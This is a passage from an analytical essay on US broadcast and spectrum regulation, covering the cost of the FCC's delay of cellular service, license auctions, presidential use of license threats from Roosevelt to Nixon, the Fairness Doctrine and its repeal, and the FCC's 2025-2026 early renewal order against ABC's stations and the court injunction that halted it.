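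The FCC's long delay protected broadcasters and sellers of older radio systems, but it hurt the public and AT&T, the largest incumbent. Fear of AT&T was a reasonable excuse for the delay, since AT&T argued that each city should have only one provider. The delay did end with two competitors.

*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) gives the best-known estimate of the cost. Hausman treated a service that nobody can buy as if its price were so high that demand is zero. The consumers' loss is then the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they would have paid. To calculate it, he needed to know how sharply demand falls as the price rises.

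He estimated demand from prices and subscriber numbers in the thirty largest markets between 1989 and 1993, adjusting for income, population and commuting time. He found that a 10 percent price increase cut demand by about 5 percent, an elasticity of 0.51. If demand falls in a straight line as prices rise, the yearly benefit to consumers is their spending divided by twice the elasticity, which comes to about $24 billion on yearly spending of about $24 billion. A curved demand line, which allows for some people willing to pay far more, gave $49.8 billion, with a standard error of $22.6 billion.

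Hausman then asked what Americans lost in 1983 because cellular service was not already well established. His answer depended on how that earlier market would have looked:

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year (1994 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher and demand halved | $16.7 billion |

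He estimated that the whole delay cost nearly $100 billion. In 1991, Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had estimated about $85 billion, assuming a ten-year delay.

The total is less certain than the yearly figures because it depends on whether a mass market could have existed in the 1970s, when the electronics were cruder and more expensive. Japan opened its first cellular system in 1979 and the Nordic countries followed in 1981, which suggests that two to four years can easily be counted as lost and the rest are debatable. At the lowest yearly figure in the table, four years would total about $67 billion, though demand in the first years of a new service would have been smaller. Nobody at the FCC could have made this calculation in 1975. Even in 1984, at the time of its breakup, AT&T was predicting about a million subscribers by 1999, and there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

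Hausman had testified for the local telephone companies in another FCC dispute, and he was arguing for lighter regulation. He also reports a comment by Greg Rosston, a former FCC economist, about why the FCC had kept AT&T from offering voice mail through its local exchanges. Rosston suggested that the commission may have used permission as a "bargaining tool" to make AT&T open its network to competitors. In this case, the commission may have used licensing against an established company while customers waited for voice mail.

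### Lotteries and auctions

Cellular licensing overwhelmed the FCC's comparative hearings. The FCC had to award two licenses in each of 734 markets, and for the first thirty markets it received 194 applications, each with a detailed engineering plan. After turning down requests for auctions, Congress had allowed lotteries in 1981, and the FCC began using them in 1984.

A lottery removed the commissioners' discretion and most of the reason to lobby them, but it also attracted people who did not want to run a telephone company. Firms known as application mills produced the engineering and financial paperwork in bulk, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett estimates that these applications wasted $500 million to $1 billion. Winners often sold their licenses to real operators and kept the money, so the market ended up determining who the operators were.

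Congress authorized license auctions in 1993. In the first auction, held in July 1994, bidders competed over 47 rounds and paid $617 million for ten paging and messaging licenses. By April 1996, total auction sales had passed $20 billion. In 1995, the FCC expected the auctioned licenses for a new generation of mobile service to give the two cellular companies in each market at least three new competitors, and it thought the prospect of this competition was already lowering prices.

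The first auction law left out ordinary radio and television and did not apply to renewals, so established broadcasters kept their free licenses. Congress extended auctions to new commercial stations in 1997.

Officials also regained influence over who got licenses when they designed auctions to help particular bidders. The FCC reserved one block of mobile licenses for small businesses and others that Congress wanted to encourage, and let them pay in installments. NextWave won $4.7 billion of these licenses (Silicon Flatirons, 2018), then went bankrupt. The FCC tried to take the licenses back, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law forbade it. The frequencies sat largely idle for years.

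### Radio without a license for each user

In May 1985 the FCC opened three bands to anyone whose equipment spread its signal over a wide range of frequencies and transmitted at no more than one watt. Microwave ovens and industrial heaters already used these bands, so few companies wanted them. Manufacturers had to get each model approved against the technical limits, but people could then use it without applying for a license. Users had to avoid causing harmful interference to licensed services and accept any interference they received.

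This is close to what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit. The FCC did not ask who the users were, what they would transmit or whether their town already had enough service, so established companies had no individual applications to oppose. In 1997 engineers agreed on the first common standard for wireless computer networks in these bands, and in 1999 manufacturers began selling equipment under the name Wi-Fi.

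The approach has limits. Low power keeps most Wi-Fi interference within a building or a street, so a single set of rules could cover millions of strangers. A television station needs a clear channel across a whole city, and equipment rules could not have determined which of five applicants should get it. Wi-Fi users also have no right to a clear signal when their neighbors buy the same equipment.

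## American stations, 1933 to 1987: presidents and license threats

Once the courts had let officials refuse a renewal over past broadcasts, station owners had good reason to stay on friendly terms with whoever was in power, especially since some licenses in the 1930s ran for only six months. Drawing on the historian David Beito, Bartlett Cleland writes in the Washington Examiner's *FDR weaponized the airwaves. Now Trump's FCC is doing it again* (2026) that the National Association of Broadcasters greeted Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration in 1933 by promising that stations would carry any speech he made "at a moment's notice." Cleland attributes the promise to fear of the regulators. Fear may have played a part, but Roosevelt was popular and the banks were failing, and broadcasters might have made the same offer even if they had needed no license.

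Another early New Deal episode is less ambiguous. A radio commissioner wrote to stations that it was "their patriotic, if not bounden and legal duty" to refuse advertisers who defied the codes of the National Recovery Administration, which oversaw industry-wide wage and price rules. Samples and Matzko quote the commissioner's reminder that stations were using facilities "loaned to them temporarily by the government." This was informal pressure, meaning that an official with licensing power made a threat or hint without issuing a formal order that a station could challenge in court.

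### Roosevelt, the newspapers and the Mayflower decision

Roosevelt's main quarrel was with newspapers. Only a quarter of them supported him in 1940, down from 41 percent in 1932. Newspapers needed no license, but radio stations did, and by 1939 newspapers owned about a third of all stations. According to Samples and Matzko, his administration privately urged the FCC during the 1936 campaign to delay or deny station licenses to several papers that backed his opponents. Members of Congress twice proposed banning newspapers from owning stations, without success. In December 1940 Roosevelt asked James Fly, the FCC chairman, when he planned to hold a hearing on newspaper ownership.

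Fly announced hearings in March 1941 and stopped issuing FM licenses to newspapers in the meantime. The hearings lasted seventeen days and led to no rule, but the newspapers' FM applications were not processed for about two and a half years. Fly told Roosevelt that he had to avoid any appearance of "punitive political considerations towards the press," which is evidence that he was not acting neutrally, though a neutral regulator could also have worried that one company might own a town's only newspaper and its only station.

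The FCC also ruled in 1941 that station owners could not broadcast their own opinions. "The broadcaster cannot be an advocate," Fly wrote. The case involved WAAB in Boston, which belonged to the Yankee Network, a frequent critic of the New Deal. When WAAB's license came up for renewal in 1939, the Mayflower Broadcasting Corporation, whose owners included a former Yankee employee, applied to replace it. The commissioners rejected Mayflower's application because it misrepresented facts, but they still reviewed WAAB's editorials and renewed its license only after Yankee promised to stop broadcasting them.

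The rule covered Roosevelt's supporters as well as his critics. Hazlett and Sosa say in *Chilling the Internet?* (1997) that it shielded the New Deal from criticism on the air. It probably did, though they give no evidence that the White House asked for the rule.

### The Fairness Doctrine

By the end of the 1940s owners were avoiding opinion altogether, and in 1949 the FCC reversed itself and let stations editorialize if they also gave other views. Under what became known as the Fairness Doctrine, a station had to cover controversial issues that mattered in its community and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting opinions. The commissioners thought that broadcasters left to themselves would offer too little serious discussion, and they wanted the public to hear the arguments on each side. Congress endorsed the doctrine in 1959.

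Under the general doctrine, a station could usually decide who would speak for the other side and when. The FCC was stricter about personal attacks and endorsements, and put both sets of rules into a regulation in 1967. A station that broadcast an attack on a named person's honesty or character had a week to notify that person, supply a script or tape, and offer time to reply. If it endorsed a candidate, it had 24 hours to offer time to the rivals. The FCC also decided in 1963, in a case about a station in Cullman, Alabama, that a station had to carry the other side for free if nobody would pay.

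Even a complaint without merit could cost a station money. If the FCC asked for a response, the station had to search its records and pay a lawyer. If it lost, it had to give away airtime it could have sold. Hazlett and Sosa, in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), call the doctrine "a tax on controversial speech." In 1963 the FCC also signaled that it would consider listeners' complaints at renewal. Anyone could file a rival application at that point, and although the FCC normally renewed the existing license, a rival meant delay and more legal bills.

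The cheapest way for a station to avoid giving away reply time was to refuse the original program. When the beverage industry prepared advertisements against a California recycling measure, the measure's supporters wired 500 stations and demanded twice as much free time from any that ran them. Two-thirds of the stations refused the advertisements without any ruling from the FCC.

Defenders of the fairness doctrine could point to speech it had added. Anti-smoking activists, for example, gained airtime by winning a complaint against CBS over cigarette advertising. The American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP, Mobil Oil and the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan all objected when the FCC abolished the doctrine in 1987. Buchanan's objection suggests that it did not work only against conservatives. In *Substantive Media Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Gregory Magarian found few people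 who had defended the doctrine in the previous two decades, and argued that regulators and the Supreme Court had come to put the market ahead of public policy.

### The campaign against conservative radio

In the early 1960s about a dozen conservative commentators each had programs on a hundred or more stations. Many of these stations were small and rural, and the commentators paid them in cash. In December 1961 Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a memorandum on how to counter the radical right. Reuther had prepared it with his brother Victor and the lawyer Joseph Rauh. Among other steps, they suggested that the FCC encourage stations to give opponents free time and that the tax authorities look at right-wing groups' tax exemptions. The memorandum shows what some of the administration's allies wanted. Officials later used both tools,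 but the memorandum alone does not prove that the administration adopted the plan.

In 1963 conservative broadcasters were attacking the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate had to approve. President Kennedy appointed a new FCC chairman, William Henry, and told him, "It is important that stations be kept fair." Two months later Henry announced that the FCC would take fairness complaints more seriously. The White House then secretly organized a citizens' committee that demanded free airtime from stations whose commentators opposed the treaty. The Cullman station had asked this committee to pay for its airtime.

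The Democratic National Committee extended the method to the 1964 election, when Lyndon Johnson faced the conservative Republican Barry Goldwater. It paid people to monitor right-wing programs and distributed a kit explaining how to demand airtime. Much of the evidence comes from a 1975 book by the journalist Fred Friendly, which Hazlett and Sosa quote at length. Bill Ruder, who had been an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they decided it was too expensive to go on. Martin Firestone, a lawyer who had worked at the FCC, predicted in a confidential report to the party that small stations would find the programs "bothersome and burdensome" and drop them. These statements are much better evidence of motive than the timing of any complaint.

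The size of the effect is harder to establish. Hazlett and Sosa say that the campaign produced 1,035 letters and 1,678 hours of free airtime, while Samples and Matzko count about 1,700 free broadcasts in the last weeks before the election. If the second figure is right and most replies lasted fifteen minutes, the total was closer to 425 hours. Samples and Matzko also say that the pressure led hundreds of stations to drop conservative programs. But they report that the administration was also using targeted tax audits against conservative broadcasters at the time, so the fairness complaints may be only part of the cause. Their claim that the FCC enforced the rules in the 1960s "without exception" against stations airing conservative programs is too strong, since the cigarette complaint against CBS came in the same decade.

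### *Red Lion* and the argument from scarcity

In late November 1964 WGCB, a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk by the Oklahoma evangelist Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about Goldwater, and said that Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station's owner, John Norris, offered him the rate Hargis had paid, $7.50 for fifteen minutes. Cook complained to the FCC, which ordered the station to give him the time.

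The Democratic National Committee had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance to make sure it was published. The committee's monitors heard the broadcast, alerted Cook and helped him with his complaints. Hargis gave his talk three weeks after Johnson had won, which doesn't fit Hazlett and Sosa's description of the case as the product of a campaign to silence Goldwater's supporters before the election. But the party's involvement is well documented, and most stations that carried Hargis then dropped him.

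The justices knew nothing of this when the Supreme Court decided *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* in June 1969. They ruled unanimously for the FCC, and Justice Byron White explained why broadcasters had weaker rights than newspapers. If a hundred people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, he reasoned, ninety must stay off the air, so nobody can have a constitutional right to a license. The ten who receive one have no better claim to it under the First Amendment than the ninety who don't. Since the government could have made all of them share the frequencies by the day or the week, it could take the smaller step of making a license holder give some airtime to a person the station had attacked. White concluded that the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount" over those of broadcasters.

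The scarcity argument does not apply to newspapers, because one publisher's printing press does not stop another's from working. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. Yet the country had several times as many radio stations as daily newspapers, and Coase had objected to the scarcity argument in 1959. In *Red Lion* (1969), Justice White defended it on the grounds that applicants were still competing for frequencies and that, even where channels were free, established stations had advantages they owed to the government's original choice.

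White traced the doctrine back to the FRC and cited its refusals to renew Brinkley's and Shuler's licenses as early examples. This understated what had happened to Shuler, who lost his station, while Norris only had to share fifteen minutes of airtime.

The broadcasters warned that owners would drop controversial programs to avoid giving free airtime for replies. White agreed that this would be serious but called the danger "at best, speculative," partly because the networks did not say they planned to cut such coverage. He was thinking of companies that could afford lawyers, but the Democrats had aimed their complaints at stations too poor to hire them. The Court left open the possibility of reconsidering if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage.

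In 1978 the Supreme Court again relied on the scarcity argument when it upheld an FCC rule that stopped newspapers from acquiring broadcast stations in their own cities. Roosevelt had wanted a rule much like it.

### WXUR

Only one station, WXUR near Philadelphia, lost its license under the Fairness Doctrine. It belonged to an organization led by Carl McIntire, a conservative Presbyterian minister. The National Council of Churches, the Urban League and B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organization, opposed renewal. Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control* quotes them as saying that the station's programs helped "create a climate of fear, prejudice and distrust of democratic institutions." The FCC refused to renew the license, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, and the station closed in 1973.

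The FCC based its decision on the fairness violations and on its finding that the owners had misrepresented their program plans when they acquired the station. One of the appeals judges who ruled against the owners relied on the misrepresentation alone. Judge David Bazelon at first voted with the majority, then changed his mind and wrote that the commission had dealt "a death blow to the licensee's freedom of speech and press." WXUR's opponents disliked what McIntire said as well as the lack of replies to his views, and removing the station added no contrasting opinion.

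### Nixon and the Washington Post's stations

Richard Nixon's staff took the Kennedy campaign as a model. Jeb Magruder, a White House aide, wrote that Kennedy's people "had no qualms about using the power available to them," and proposed monitoring broadcasts and filing complaints through the FCC. The television networks needed no license themselves, but each owned stations that did, which also made ABC vulnerable in 2025. In September 1970 another aide, Charles Colson, visited the heads of the three networks in New York. He reported that they were "very much afraid of us" and that ABC would "do anything we want."

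Colson had reason to exaggerate his success to his superiors. CBS executives also told him that every administration had asked for better coverage, and that Nixon's had been slower to complain than others. But in mid-1973 CBS stopped following presidential speeches with immediate analysis. Its chairman, William Paley, said he only wanted fairer coverage. CBS resumed the analysis months later, after a memorandum about Paley's meeting with White House staff leaked.

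After the 1972 election, Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House telecommunications office, offered local stations longer licenses and more protection from rival applicants. In return, the stations would have to answer at renewal for bias in the network programs they carried. Newspapers and broadcasters attacked the plan, and the administration dropped it.

By then the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, in which men working for Nixon's reelection campaign had broken into the Democratic Party's offices. The newspaper needed no government license, but its parent company owned television stations that did, including WPLG in Miami and WJXT in Jacksonville, Florida. On September 15, 1972, Nixon discussed the paper with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, and his lawyer, John Dean. The House Judiciary Committee's *Comparison of White House and Judiciary Committee Transcripts*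 (1974) records him saying that "the Post is going to have damnable, damnable problems out of this one." He said it had a television station and would have to get the license renewed, and he asked when the renewal was due. Dean said that outsiders were increasingly filing against existing license holders, and Nixon replied that it would be "God damn active here."

Nixon did not name a Florida station or order anyone to file. A fuller transcript, the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*, shows that he had just complained about not having used the FBI or the Justice Department against his enemies, and promised that "things are going to change now." The White House cut the remarks about the station from the transcript it published in April 1974, deeming them irrelevant, according to Time's *Watergate*. They became public a few weeks later, when the committee's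 version leaked.

Rivals applied for the two Florida stations' licenses between late December 1972 and early January 1973. Talbot D'Alemberte, a lawyer who helped defend the stations, recalls in *A Rememberance of Courage* (2002) that Florida had about thirty television stations and that only the Post's two drew challengers. The applicants were newly formed companies with close political ties to Nixon and his vice president, Spiro Agnew, and no broadcasting experience. They said they wanted more local control.

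D'Alemberte is a partisan witness, but the selection of targets, the applicants' connections and the September conversation are strong evidence of a political motive. There is less evidence that the White House organized the challenges. By Hazlett and Sosa's account, Nixon allies had already challenged the Miami station in 1970, two years before Watergate, so its opponents may not have needed White House prompting. They could also have wanted the license because it was valuable. The company had paid $20 million for the station in 1969, mostly for the license.

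Katharine Graham, who ran the company, had to pay substantial legal fees and make appearances in Miami to show her commitment to the city. In the months after the challenges, the company's share price fell from $38 to about $16 or $17. Share prices fell generally in 1973, so the challenges can't account for the whole loss. Graham refused to discuss a compromise, and the company spent more on the stations' news programs. The challengers eventually gave up, and the FCC renewed both licenses. D'Alemberte credits Dean Burch, the FCC chairman and a former chairman of the Republican National Committee, with acting honestly. The *Post* continued its Watergate coverage throughout.

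### The 1987 repeal

In 1985, after an inquiry into whether the fairness doctrine had a "chilling" effect, the FCC reversed its earlier support for the rule and concluded that stations were covering as little controversy as they could. The commissioners relied mainly on testimony from broadcasters, who wanted to be rid of the rule. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, with support from conservatives such as Newt Gingrich and Phyllis Schlafly, but President Reagan vetoed it. The FCC abolished the doctrine that August.

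Hazlett and Sosa used the repeal to test whether the doctrine had discouraged discussion. They took the main formats of American radio stations from 1975 to 1995 from an industry yearbook, counting any format a station broadcast for more than twenty hours a week. Their "information" category combined news, talk, news/talk and public affairs.

| Share of formats | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| AM, information | 4.3% | 27.6% |
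| AM, music | 90.8% | 51.7% |
| FM, information | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| FM, music | 89.8% | 79.6% |

Nearly all the growth in information formats on AM radio came after the repeal of the fairness doctrine. About 6.7 percent of AM stations had such formats in 1987, and the share rose by almost 21 percentage points in the next eight years. A 1981 deregulation that ended guidelines on how much nonentertainment programming a station should carry seems to have had little effect. Hazlett and Sosa concluded that stations had avoided talk because they feared complaints.

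The rival explanation is that music listeners were moving to FM, which sounds better, and AM stations had to find something else to broadcast. The number of FM stations doubled over the period, while the number of AM stations grew by 11 percent. The timing favors Hazlett and Sosa, since FM had overtaken AM years before the repeal and AM stations did not turn to talk in large numbers until afterward. But if fear of complaints had been the main obstacle, FM stations should also have added a good deal of talk after the repeal, and they added little. AM stations also took up formats unrelated to the doctrine. The number broadcasting in Spanish rose from 62 to 286, and sports, which the yearbook did not list in 1975, had 325 stations by 1995.

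The two explanations can be combined, and Hazlett and Sosa partly do so when they say that repeal let AM stations exploit their advantage in talk. Rush Limbaugh's national program, which began in 1988, also showed station owners that political talk could attract large audiences. The FCC kept the personal attack rule at issue in *Red Lion* until a court ordered it to drop the rule in 2000, so the boom in talk radio began while stations could still be required to give free airtime to people their hosts had attacked.

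The formats measure only how much talk stations broadcast, which was the first of the doctrine's two aims. A station counted as "information" whether it presented both sides of an argument or only one.

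## The FCC and ABC's station licenses, 2025 to 2026

In 1996 Congress made station licenses much more secure by raising the maximum term to eight years, from five for television, and specifying the conditions under which the FCC had to renew them. In April 2026 the FCC nonetheless ordered eight ABC-owned television stations to apply for renewal years early, a day after President Trump called on the network to fire a comedian. A federal judge stopped the review in November.

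### Renewal since 1996

Congress put the current renewal standard into section 309(k) of the Communications Act, the 1934 law that created the FCC. The FCC must renew a license if the station served the public interest over the license term, the owner committed no serious violations, and any lesser violations did not amount to a pattern of abuse. In its notice on the ABC applications, the FCC quoted the statute's requirement that it make these findings "with respect to that station," meaning on each station's own record. If a station falls short, the FCC can still renew its license with conditions or for a shorter term. It can refuse only after offering a hearing and finding that no mitigating facts justify a lesser penalty.

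The 1996 law still did not define "public interest," but it also barred the commissioners from considering whether someone else would serve the public better. A new company can no longer compete for a license that is up for renewal, as Nixon's allies did with the *Washington Post*'s Florida stations. Outsiders can still petition the FCC to deny the renewal.

Revoking a license before it expires is harder than refusing to renew it. The FCC has to order the holder to show why it should keep the license, offer a hearing at which the commission carries the burden of proof, and then defend the result in a federal appeals court. At a renewal hearing, the station generally carries the burden. No statute fixes how long either process takes, and a contested case can run for years. WXUR's license came up for renewal in 1966, and the station closed in 1973.

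An FCC rule also lets the commission demand an early renewal application if it considers this essential to a hearing or investigation. Before the ABC order, it had last done so in 1972. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group that opposed the order, argues that the FCC used the rule to sidestep the hearing that revocation requires. That is slightly overstated, because a station would still get a hearing before losing a renewal, but an early application does let the commission shift the burden of proof to the station.

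### Jimmy Kimmel, September 2025

Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, became FCC chairman in January 2025. According to Lawfare, he soon reopened a conservative organization's complaints about CBS, ABC and NBC. The CBS complaint, which the FCC had already rejected, accused the network of editing a *60 Minutes* interview to help Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. It relied on the FCC's policy against news distortion, which Carr had earlier called "a very, very narrow rule." In March 2025 he also opened an inquiry into whether Disney, ABC's owner, had discriminated against employees through its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs.

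That September the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts a late-night show on ABC, accused Trump's supporters of trying to score political points from the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two days later Carr said on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said the companies could find ways to take action on Kimmel, or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead." He also raised the possibility of fines and license revocation for stations that aired the show, as Leventoff, Sanders and colleagues (2026), lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union and other free-speech groups, point out in a joint comment to the FCC.

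Most stations that carry ABC's programs belong to other companies. Within hours of Carr's remarks, two of the largest station owners, Nexstar and Sinclair, said they would stop airing Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended him. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, Tegna, but said it had decided on its own to stop airing the show. After a public outcry, ABC brought the show back in less than a week, and Nexstar and Sinclair resumed airing it a few days later.

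Carr never issued an order. He relied on informal pressure, as the radio commissioner had in 1933, but he applied it in public.

### The order of April 28, 2026

On April 27, 2026, Trump called for Kimmel to be fired over another joke. In an interview the same day, Carr called Disney's DEI policies "pretty bad" and said there was evidence that the company had categorized employees by race and gender. The next day the FCC's Media Bureau, the staff office that handles station licenses, ordered all eight ABC-owned stations, including those in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, to apply for renewal by May 28.

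None of ABC's station licenses was due for renewal before October 2028. In its complaint, ABC (2026) listed expiry dates from December 2028, for the station in Durham, North Carolina, to August 2031, for the one in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia station was less than three years into its eight-year term. The FCC had never before reviewed all of a network's own stations at once, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026).

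The FCC said it was looking into possible violations of its equal employment rules, which forbid discrimination and require stations to recruit widely. WABC-TV, ABC's New York station, objected in a filing with its application that the commission had never announced whether or when a diversity program breaks those rules. If that is true, ABC could hardly have known what to avoid, and a lawful inquiry would normally have begun by telling broadcasters when such programs break the rules.

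Carr soon said the review would cover whether the stations served the public interest as well as their hiring, and conservative groups petitioned the FCC to deny the renewals, alleging that ABC was biased. On July 16 ABC chose not to carry a primetime address by Trump on its television network. Six days later, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports, Carr said the license review would take that decision into account. In 1933, by contrast, broadcasters had volunteered to carry any speech Roosevelt made.

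Carr's July statement is hard to reconcile with the official reason for the order, because whether ABC broadcasts a speech has nothing to do with whether Disney discriminates against its employees.

### The lawsuit

In December 2024 Disney agreed to pay $16 million, including legal fees, to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought against ABC News, although many outside lawyers thought Disney had the stronger case. Josh D'Amaro became chief executive in March 2026, and on August 18 Disney, ABC and the eight stations sued the FCC in federal district court in Washington. They argued that the early review was retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. Mark Fowler, the Reagan appointee who chaired the FCC during its 1985 inquiry into the fairness doctrine, gave a declaration supporting their request to halt the review.

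The FCC answered on September 3. It said it had ordered early renewal because it needed more information for the discrimination inquiry, and it complained that Disney was slow to produce documents. It argued that an injunction "would only hobble" its investigation and that the suit was premature because the agency had not refused any renewal. It also said ABC was in the wrong court, because Congress requires challenges to FCC orders to be filed directly in the federal appeals courts.

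Some facts support the FCC's account. The Disney inquiry began a year before the April joke, and Carr opened a similar one into Comcast, NBC's owner. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* reports that Verizon and AT&T, which do not employ late-night comedians, also agreed to end their diversity programs to win approval for mergers. Carr's hostility to these programs therefore looks genuine. In *Amicus Brief of the Center for American Rights*, Mills and Suhr (2026) told the court that the inquiry was real and not a pretext. Carr had reopened their organization's complaints against the networks.

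Even if the FCC's hiring inquiry was genuine, the commission could still have used it to punish ABC. The FCC can send a company written questions, issue subpoenas and fine it for not answering, all without putting a license at stake. At the hearing on October 6, Judge Loren AliKhan let both sides file further briefs on which other tools the FCC could have used to get Disney's documents. ABC responded that the commission had effectively admitted that the hiring inquiry could not justify threatening the licenses, according to Law360's *FCC Using 'Excuses' To Threaten Licenses, ABC Says*.

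### A penalty without a decision

By October the FCC had not denied a renewal or scheduled a hearing on one, and all eight stations were still broadcasting. ABC's lawyer told the judge that the FCC was making the company sit with its "head on a guillotine." An article on the case in *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, made the same point in its title, *The Sanction Is the Docket*.

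The FCC has no firm deadline for deciding a renewal. While an application is pending, the commission can add new matters to it, as Carr did with the July speech, so the station has to treat each program as possible evidence. The station could appeal a refusal, but it has nothing to appeal while the application is pending. Granting the renewal after two years would end the case but would not undo any changes the station had made to its programs. The order also came from the FCC's staff, and a company normally has to ask the full commission to review a staff order before it can go to an appeals court.

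If the judge had accepted the FCC's arguments about both timing and the proper court, ABC could have gone to court only after the FCC had acted on a license.

NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) summarizes several programming decisions that ABC's lawyers said the network made under pressure. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, went on YouTube instead of television. The talk show *The View* stopped hosting candidates in the months before the fall elections. ABC also streamed Trump's July address on its digital news service, which the lawyers said it would not otherwise have done.

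These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the license review may not explain everything they describe. Carr was separately trying to apply the equal-time rule for candidates, which dates from 1927, to *The View*, though ABC says the FCC had expressly exempted the show. A network worried about equal time would also have kept candidates off the air, even if its licenses had been safe until 2028. But ABC's equal-time dispute was with the same regulator, and a broadcaster with eight pending renewals had more to lose by testing the rule.

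### The injunction

AliKhan issued a preliminary injunction on November 25, stopping the early review while the lawsuit continues. To get one, a party must show that it will probably win and that waiting for a final judgment would cause harm no later ruling could repair. A retaliation claim requires protected speech, an official action serious enough to discourage an ordinary speaker, and a causal link between the two.

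The free speech question was the simplest. The administration had objected to Kimmel's jokes, remarks by the hosts of *The View* and the way ABC's moderators handled a presidential debate in September 2024. The First Amendment protects satire, commentary and news coverage, including on television. In *Red Lion* the Supreme Court had allowed the FCC to make a station share its airtime, which is different from punishing a station for its opinions.

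On the second part, the FCC could point out that it had not yet taken anything from ABC. AliKhan answered that the possible loss of its licenses was "existential," and that early renewal proceedings were enough "to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness." She held that a premature review ordered in retaliation is unlawful in itself and hard to reverse later. For the same reason, she rejected the argument that ABC had sued too soon, and she refused to dismiss the case.

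AliKhan relied heavily on Trump's and Carr's public statements in assessing the causal link. She traced Trump's remarks back to 2020, when he asked how ABC could keep a license, and counted eleven calls over the past two years for the FCC to take away the network's licenses, the latest in July 2026. She wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders." She also found that Disney had responded to every query in the diversity inquiry, which undercut the FCC's stated reason for needing the applications. She concluded that this was "not a close case."

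The evidence goes beyond a suspicious date, but it differs from the evidence in the earlier cases. Historians could show what the Kennedy and Nixon circles wanted because memoranda and tapes came out years later. AliKhan had public statements made during the events, several of which the FCC chairman followed with official action. She had no internal FCC document explaining why the order went out on April 28. Her finding on causation is also provisional, since she ruled only that ABC had shown enough "at this stage."

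Six weeks before AliKhan's ruling, Judge Timothy Kelly found probable retaliation in a similar case, after the White House barred reporters from CNN, MS NOW and Politico. The FCC's supporters may discount AliKhan's ruling because Biden appointed her, but Trump appointed Kelly. The White House has continued to limit those reporters' access to the president despite Kelly's order.

AliKhan refused ABC's broader request to forbid "any actions, formal or informal," meant to coerce its editorial choices. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that she did so because ABC had not specified what future threats it expected beyond the renewal proceedings. Judges are reluctant to issue orders that vague because nobody could tell in advance which remarks by an FCC chairman would violate them. The injunction therefore stops the formal proceeding, but Carr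 can still make remarks like those of September 2025, though each could bring a new lawsuit. The FCC can also continue investigating Disney's hiring.

An FCC spokesperson called the decision to grant ABC's motion "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law." *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reported on November 30 that Carr said the commission would appeal. No report of an appeal had appeared by December 5, and the government generally has sixty days to file one. Even if the injunction survives, the Durham station's ordinary renewal will come up in late 2028, before Trump's term ends.

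### What other broadcasters did

The FCC had made clear that other broadcasters might also have to file for early renewal. On May 28, the day the eight stations filed, it issued a notice reminding all broadcasters of their public interest obligations. *FCC Puts Broadcasters on Notice of Public Interest Expectations*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the notice's list of possible responses to a station that falls short, which included short renewals, hearings and "requiring a licensee to file an early license renewal application."

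The National Association of Broadcasters objected to the ABC order, which its president, Curtis LeGeyt, said "creates significant uncertainty for all broadcasters," according to TV Tech's *NAB Criticizes FCC for Ordering Early Renewal of ABC-Owned Stations*. A group of former FCC chairs, commissioners and senior staff also opposed the order. Their lawyers, Goodman, Lopez and colleagues (2026), called the proceeding "unprecedented in the history of the Federal Communications Commission." They overlooked the 1972 order, unless they meant that the proceeding's scale was unprecedented.

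Individual companies were more cautious, particularly those that needed FCC approval. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over the Harris interview. Later that month the FCC approved Paramount's sale to Skydance, a film company. Paramount and Nexstar were among the companies that agreed to end diversity programs to get their deals approved. The FCC reviews these mergers because they transfer licenses, and it used that review to change employment policies that had little to do with who should hold a frequency.

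By mid-November the court in the ABC case had accepted briefs from press organizations, free-speech groups and the Republican Party's two congressional campaign committees. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* lists no brief that another television network filed in its own name.

After the ruling, Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, called the FCC a "paper tiger" and urged other broadcasters to "choose courage over capitulation" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). Her advice is easier for large companies to follow than for small ones. Disney could afford a major lawsuit, but it still spent seven months under the early renewal order before a judge halted the review.

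## State control of broadcasting in Germany, Venezuela and Hungary

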